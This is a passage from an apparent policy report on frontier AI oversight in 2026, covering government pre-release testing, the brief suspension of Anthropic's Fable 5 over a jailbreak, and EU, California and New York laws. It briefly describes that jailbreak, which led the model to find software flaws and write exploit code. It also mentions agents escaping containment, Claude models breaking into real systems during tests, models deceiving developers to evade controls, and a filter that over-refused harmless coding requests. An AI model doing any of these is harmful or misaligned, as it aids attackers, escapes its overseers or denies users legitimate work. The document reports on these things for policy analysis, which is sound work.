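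Secrecy helps keep the benchmark's questions out of training data, but it also means developers cannot tell for themselves whether their models will qualify, so the framework has to let them ask. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent help with a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model, although the White House commitments of 2023 had listed both dangers.

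Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also helps choose those partners. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public's.

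Thirty days is enough for most of the tests described earlier, but rarely for a large uplift trial. It is also the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This reassured companies less than it could have, because the limit covers only powers that officials might claim under that section, and in section 5 Trump left every agency's existing legal authority intact.

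The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also pointed out that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers, and that the order provided no new funding.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

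Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power unrelated to section 3. The Congressional Research Service briefly describes this as a requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model, but statements from the company and officials establish most of what happened.

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. The company described the letter that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had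 sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

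The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

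If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to measure marginal risk would then have been a reason against withdrawing the model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but other people could also test the models used in the comparison. The government may have had further evidence, though by 12 June it had given Anthropic only a verbal account of one jailbreak.

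The testing agreements do not seem to have guided the decision. Before launch, the US government and UK AISI had both helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards, as part of an effort that took thousands of hours across all the teams involved. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist, and three days later one was apparently enough for users to lose access to the model.

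On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. The order had also affected the NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos model, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

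Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out. The known change was a filter that applied to Americans and foreigners alike. This suggests that the government was actually worried about the jailbreak, and that it used export controls because they were the quickest legal tool available.

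A government needs a way to act fast when someone discovers a serious flaw after release. But in this case nobody had stated in advance how serious a flaw had to be to justify action, and Anthropic could not tell from the letter what would satisfy the department. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

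In response, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it.

The Amazon case shows why a single label such as "minor" would not be enough. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique added almost no ability and worked for few tasks, so it would score low on ability and breadth under the proposal. It would probably score high on ease, since using it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's draft did not include a rule for combining the scores, so companies and officials could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

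Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered staff and computing power to help with the tests, and said it would quickly report serious jailbreaks. These promises would give government testers a better chance of finding a problem before launch, but Anthropic did not promise to wait for their approval.

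### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. It showed the government its plans and, at the government's request, limited the launch on 26 June to a small group of partners. It also shared the partners' names with officials. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described this as voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

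Other accounts make the arrangement sound less voluntary. The Decoder quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Although OpenAI had agreed to the delay, Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval from government agencies, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware.

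CAISI ran further tests, and on 7 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 two days later. It had no legal duty to wait, but the government had just forced a rival's best model offline, and most companies in that position would treat a request from the Commerce Secretary as close to an order.

CAISI had an unusually visible part in this decision for an institute without a veto. It had influence because officials were willing to delay the launch until it had finished testing. The public did not learn what result would have kept GPT-5.6 from its wider release.

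### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was meant to replace this kind of improvisation. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that a White House official said the administration had completed it on time. Officials discussed it that day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They had no plan to publish it, and no official text appears to have been released by early December. Outsiders know about it only through people who attended the briefing or spoke to those who did.

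*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The companies could hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and a mixed group of officials would review it.

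Even that number is uncertain. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) described access at least 30 days before a model reached the public. A company that handed over its model for a week could meet Nolan's version but would fall well short of SiliconANGLE's. Only someone with the text can tell which version is right.

The administration reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing these models avoids a weakness of the GPT-4 test, in which the outside evaluators never had the version that OpenAI released. But it also means the government reviews a model when changes are hardest to make, because the developer has finished training and has a launch date in mind.

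Another reported rule would limit employees' access to the model during the review. If officials apply it strictly, it will restrict internal use more than most company frameworks do. But staff may have been using earlier versions for months before a model is ready to launch, so theft or sabotage could happen before the restriction takes effect.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Some companies working on these models feared that customers would prefer closed ones that seemed to have government approval. Others thought the omission would help developers who were trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. The omission is hard to defend on safety grounds, because developers cannot withdraw open-weight models once they have released them. A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, the Chinese developers whose open models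 most worry the US government, but it could at least have included American developers of such models.

Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, said a "de facto licensing regime" was developing in secret.

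There are good reasons to classify the benchmark's questions. Whether to classify the exact threshold is harder to decide, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the names of the agencies involved would not help an attacker, and smaller developers need this information to prepare.

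### A testing centre without a permanent head

On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found that the center had serious troubles.

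The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of the centre. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a budget of at least $84 million a year, which would roughly match UK AISI's.

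A small budget affects the centre's independence as well as the number of tests it can run. Long agent tasks need a great deal of computing power, and Anthropic has offered to supply some of it. This helps the centre do its work but makes a government tester depend on a company it is testing. Private evaluators such as METR have the same problem when they rely on developers for free access to models.

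The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Some critics fear that the White House will politicise the work, and that officials could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. The administration has largely left companies to police themselves, so it might not welcome a report that they are doing it badly. Others think that a small office inside the Commerce Department needs powerful allies, and that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The GPT-5.6 case gives this view some support. CAISI's tests mattered in July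 because senior officials were waiting for them. The Institute for Progress also wants the centre to be able to advise senior officials directly.

The White House could interfere with CAISSI or only listen to it. If CAISSI published its methods and main findings, outsiders could compare them with those of the developers and UK AISI and notice if the American results were oddly mild. While it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House is interfering, so the halt to publication is a bigger problem than the reporting line.

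### The Joint Commitment beside the 2023 pledges

On the day he changed the government's word for AI, Trump also signed a two-page voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its wording. All of these companies except xAI had signed the White House commitments in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft had also signed those commitments but did not sign the new accord.

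The companies promised what they called four layers of controls and audits. They would monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More powerful than the industry frontier (July) or the company's own best (September) | "Frontier models", with no definition in the reported text |
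| When | Before major public releases | During training and deployment |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-copying, societal risks | Areas "like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats |
| Models that act on their own | Test for self-copying and control of physical systems | Ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| Outsiders | Independent experts help with red teaming | An independent auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work |
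| Responsibility inside the company | Nothing specified | An internal checking team and a board committee |
| Bad results | Nothing specified | Fix the issues found |
| Public reports | One for each significant release | Not among the four layers |
| Theft of model weights | Security against outsiders and insiders | Not among the four layers |
| Bias and labelling of AI content | Research on bias, and labels for AI-made images and audio | Not among the four layers |
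| Shared standards | Join or create a forum | Meet regularly to set standards |
| Relation to law | Applies until similar regulation takes effect | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |

The 2026 text is better on how a company runs its controls. In 2023, no commitment required anyone senior to read the red-teaming results, so a company could file them and release the model. Now a board committee has to receive reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The promise also covers training, so it applies to models that a company has not yet released. The clause about unintended hacking addresses a danger that was mostly theoretical in 2023 and that several signatories had since encountered in their own tests.

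Its main weakness is that the reported layers keep the results inside the company. The auditor reports to the board, and there is no equivalent of the 2023 promise of a public report. The companies can still publish system cards, and the older commitments may still apply, but Meta has not promised to disclose whether its auditor found a serious fault. The companies also agreed to fix issues but not to delay a release until they had done so.

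Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, carried by CP24). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the year's hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety.

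Unlike the 2023 pledges, the accord now has deadlines. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They would have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would aim to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post reported these deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

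These dates make it possible to tell if a company does nothing. The auditors may start work a month before the standards they are meant to check against exist, which is a little odd. Each company also sets its own standards, so two auditors could approve quite different levels of protection. As of November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance with the accord.

### UK AISI and its dependence on goodwill

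Britain's institute has more money than CAISI and has kept publishing. It started in November 2023, after the Bletchley summit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that its tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Other institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

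The institute's published work has been useful to readers who would otherwise have only a developer's word. The institute reported in detail how far Mythos Preview got through a simulated attack, and it disclosed its own failure to contain agents in July. That disclosure is useful because readers can't take government testers on trust any more than they can companies.

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and it does not control how long it has to test one. It had limited time with GPT-6 Astra and could not finish some of its tests. Because most of the leading developers are American, access depends on the American government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

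That became clear on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and Reuters relayed it in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the public account of the request and its withdrawal comes from the press.

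The American government might reasonably want to test a new American model first, particularly if the model's capabilities bear on its own secrets. But if American officials take 30 days and the developer launches soon afterwards, British testers have only the short time in between. Testing in parallel would avoid this, and under the earlier arrangements both governments had tested Fable 5 before its launch.

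A second tester can also greatly reduce the chance of missing a dangerous ability. If, for example, each institute has a 30% chance of missing a particular ability and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). In practice the gain is smaller, because the two institutes share software and may receive the same version of the model from the same developer. The gain is largest when they use different experts and tasks, which is a reason not to have one institute wait for the other's verdict.

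Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted providers, and that it lead research in neglected areas such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. This would give the institute something to offer if it again failed to get access. It would not replace the tests, because a research programme cannot show what a forthcoming model could do to a British hospital's network. Britain would need legislation to give the institute a right to early access, and a developer that disliked the terms could still launch in other countries first.

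## Laws that turn assessment guidelines into duties

Companies that broke the voluntary commitments of 2023 risked mainly bad publicity. Developers of the largest models now also risk fines in the European Union and California, and will in New York from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all build on practices that leading companies had already adopted. Under all three laws, the developer still decides most of what counts as a bad result.

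### Four ways to make a norm binding

A developer may want to release a new model even though its tests suggest the model could help a beginner break into a hospital's network. A regulator's options then depend on how legislators turned the assessment guidelines into law.

The lightest method, which California and New York chose, is to require each company to publish a safety policy and follow it. A company that promises stronger filters for a certain kind of model and does not install them breaks the law, but it probably does not if its policy left the decision to its managers' judgement.

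Legislators can instead require every covered developer to carry out specific assessments. A company that skipped the hacking tests would then break the law, whatever its own policy said. But testing methods change faster than statutes, so legislators usually write such duties in general terms and leave the details to others.

A code of practice or a technical standard can supply those details. A company that follows one can prove compliance more easily, and may get a formal presumption that it has complied. A company can instead use another method, but must then show that it is adequate. The EU combines such codes and standards with specified assessments.

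Under an approval requirement, the developer cannot release the model until an authority agrees. A slow regulator therefore hurts the developer by holding up the release, whereas under the other three methods it only acts too late. China requires something close to approval for public chatbots, and some American proposals would introduce it for frontier models.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

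The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that used less computing power. The threshold is therefore a first filter, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

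Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The Act does not specify which dangerous capabilities to test for, how many attempts to make, or which results would be too risky.

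The safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. These could include discrimination, but companies have to examine it only if they identify it as a systemic risk of their model.

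For each risk, the developer sets acceptance criteria in advance, including measurable levels of capability. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with its criteria. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk enough. In the hospital example, the developer would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, rather than simply publish the worrying result alongside the model.

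That explanation goes into a Model Report, which the developer gives to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report. The report must describe conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither, so this is an advance. It mostly benefits the AI Office, though, because the public gets only a summary, and only to the extent that publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

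Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised European standards give a formal presumption of conformity. When the code opened for signature, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to meet Article 55 by other means, and the Commission can ask it for more information because there is no common text to check Meta's compliance against.

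The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code, for those tests. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses these demands faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

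None of this amounts to approval before release. The AI Office may first see the full report on the day the model launches. That may be soon enough for an online service, because the Commission can still order changes, but it is too late for an open-weight model.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside California's law. The main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

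The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If a criminal closely directs a model through a cyberattack on a hospital, the harm may therefore not count under the cyberattack category, although most uplift trials measure how much a model helps human attackers.

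The definition also settles an argument about baselines by excluding information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot defend an answer about weapons by saying that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This prevents one form of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, at least for information.

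Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights, and manage risks from internal use. By the time they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of any assessment of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

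Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably not excuse a missing report under SB 53. The law defines releasing a model as making it available to others for use, except when access is given mainly for development or evaluation. It is less clear about variants such as GPT-5.4 Pro. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a model differs enough from the last one to need a new report.

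California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut it from $10 million late in the process, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $1.5 billion. Penalties for several violations would add up, but the Californian penalty works mostly through embarrassment and the threat of a public lawsuit.

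Employees may be the law's best source of evidence. If staff who assess or manage serious risks report a substantial danger or a violation, SB 53 forbids developers to punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. A company that retaliates has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Legislators removed contractors from this protection.

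### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She complained in her memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and lawmakers agreed to replace most of the text with California's.

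The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it says developers must describe their practices "in detail". They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *S. 8828* does not include California's protections for whistleblowers.

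New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the duties can grow without a new statute. Large developers pay for the office through a compulsory charge, so they cannot withdraw the money if they dislike a decision, whereas they could withdraw computing power lent to the federal testing centre.

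No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and a company can file it without having tested anything. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
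| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties fall on | Any developer supplying such a model in the EU | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Assessment | Evaluation required by law, with details in the code | Whatever the company's framework promises | Whatever the company's framework promises |
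| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power over an unsafe model | Commission can restrict or withdraw it | None | None |

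### What happened to outside testing

In 2023 the White House and the British government only asked developers to use outside testers, but the EU's code requires its signatories to do so. For each systemic risk, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. It can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one it has already assessed properly, or if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but suitable ones may not apply to a developer that offers poor terms.

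The rule is weaker still for companies that have not signed the code. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models and do adversarial testing, but not to use outside testers, so they could try to show that their internal tests were enough.

California requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they were involved in testing each model. The developer may lawfully report no involvement, unless its own framework promised some. Earlier Californian proposals had included compulsory third-party audits, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York's RAISE Act also required outside auditors when it was introduced, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version has only California's disclosure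 duties, with more detail.

### What happened to thresholds set in advance

The EU's code keeps most of what the British government proposed in 2023. Signatories define measurable levels of capability in advance and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The wording is firmer than in 2023, but companies still choose the levels. Two signatories could set very different levels for help with a cyberattack, and the AI Office would have to argue that one of them was inadequate.

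SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, but does not require it to stop at them. Any duty to stop comes from the developer's own framework. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain level and then releases one, it can be liable for breaking its own policy. This gives companies a reason to promise less and write vaguely, which New York's "in detail" requirement may partly correct.

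Companies can also change their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its current framework but lets it weaken that framework without anyone's permission. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's June 2025 RAISE bill barred large developers from releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The final law drops this ban, though it lowers the number of victims that counts as a catastrophe to more than 50.

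One argument for dropping the ban was that courts would have had to define "unreasonable", probably after a disaster, so a cautious company could not have known in advance how to comply. California had already met strong opposition to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics thought the earlier bill's compulsory shutdown mechanism was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. However, courts apply standards of reasonableness to other dangerous products, and a general duty of that kind would also have covered a company that carefully followed a policy that was too weak.

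### The first year under SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is the fullest assessment so far of California's SB 53. It describes the law as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may fix bad rules in place but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and is meant to let public bodies check it. Legislators can then base later laws on what everyone has learned.

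The report is mostly about choices that California still has to make after a year, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues want the state to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Several contributors, who know the subject well, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the incident reports, so they are not detached from it.

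Critics doubt the "verify" half. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this criticism, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries written by the companies but no power to inspect a model, demand full test results or send in an auditor. The summaries have some value because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

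The hacking incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in incident reporting, because most of them would not be critical safety incidents under SB 53. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

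By that definition, Anthropic probably had no duty to report the four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, since nobody was hurt. A developer also wouldn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters until somebody was injured, when the warning would be of little use. The EU's code is much better here, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of parameters, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure such as a hospital network.

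California also does not have to publish anything about incidents yet. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that combines and anonymises the reports, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions. Until the first summary appears, outsiders cannot tell from official figures how many incidents companies have reported, if any.

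### Federal bills and the power to block a release

The federal government's pre-release testing remains voluntary. In 2026 members of Congress and companies proposed several ways to make it compulsory, but disagreed most about what should happen when a model does badly.

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). Developers would have to register each model and give the National Security Agency its weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). A company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. These fines would punish a company for withholding its model from the testers, but punishing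 it for a bad result would require a further rule defining which results are unacceptable.

Warner's text in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines frontier models by their ability, with or without modification, to perform tasks that seriously threaten security, public health or safety. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that falls below California's computing threshold. But developers might not know whether the law covered a model until they had tested it.

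OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June, proposing a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before each release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four major models a year and CAISI evaluated them one at a time, taking 30 days for each, it could finish about 12 of the 20. The other eight would reach customers without a completed evaluation.

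An evaluation can change what a company does even if officials cannot veto a release. Officials would learn of a danger before the public was exposed to it, and a developer that ignored their findings would have trouble claiming later that it had not known. How much this deters developers depends on the rules on liability, which Khan notes the blueprint reduces to a single principle. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

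A veto is difficult to use well because testers can pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed how much an official can disrupt when nobody has set the standard in advance. A veto makes more sense for dangers with a tested threshold, such as measurable uplift in biology, than for loss of control, where Khan finds no accepted way to measure the risk.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the draft, whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough depends partly on the model's anticipated benefits. In July they turned one part of it into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large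 developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). This would restore at the national level the outside check that California and New York dropped. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

Senate negotiators considered going further, with a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that on 15 September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

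Neither effort got a vote before the November elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill by 29 September. The same day, according to Warner's office, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome doesn't show how the bill would have fared in an ordinary vote.

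### Attempts to override state laws

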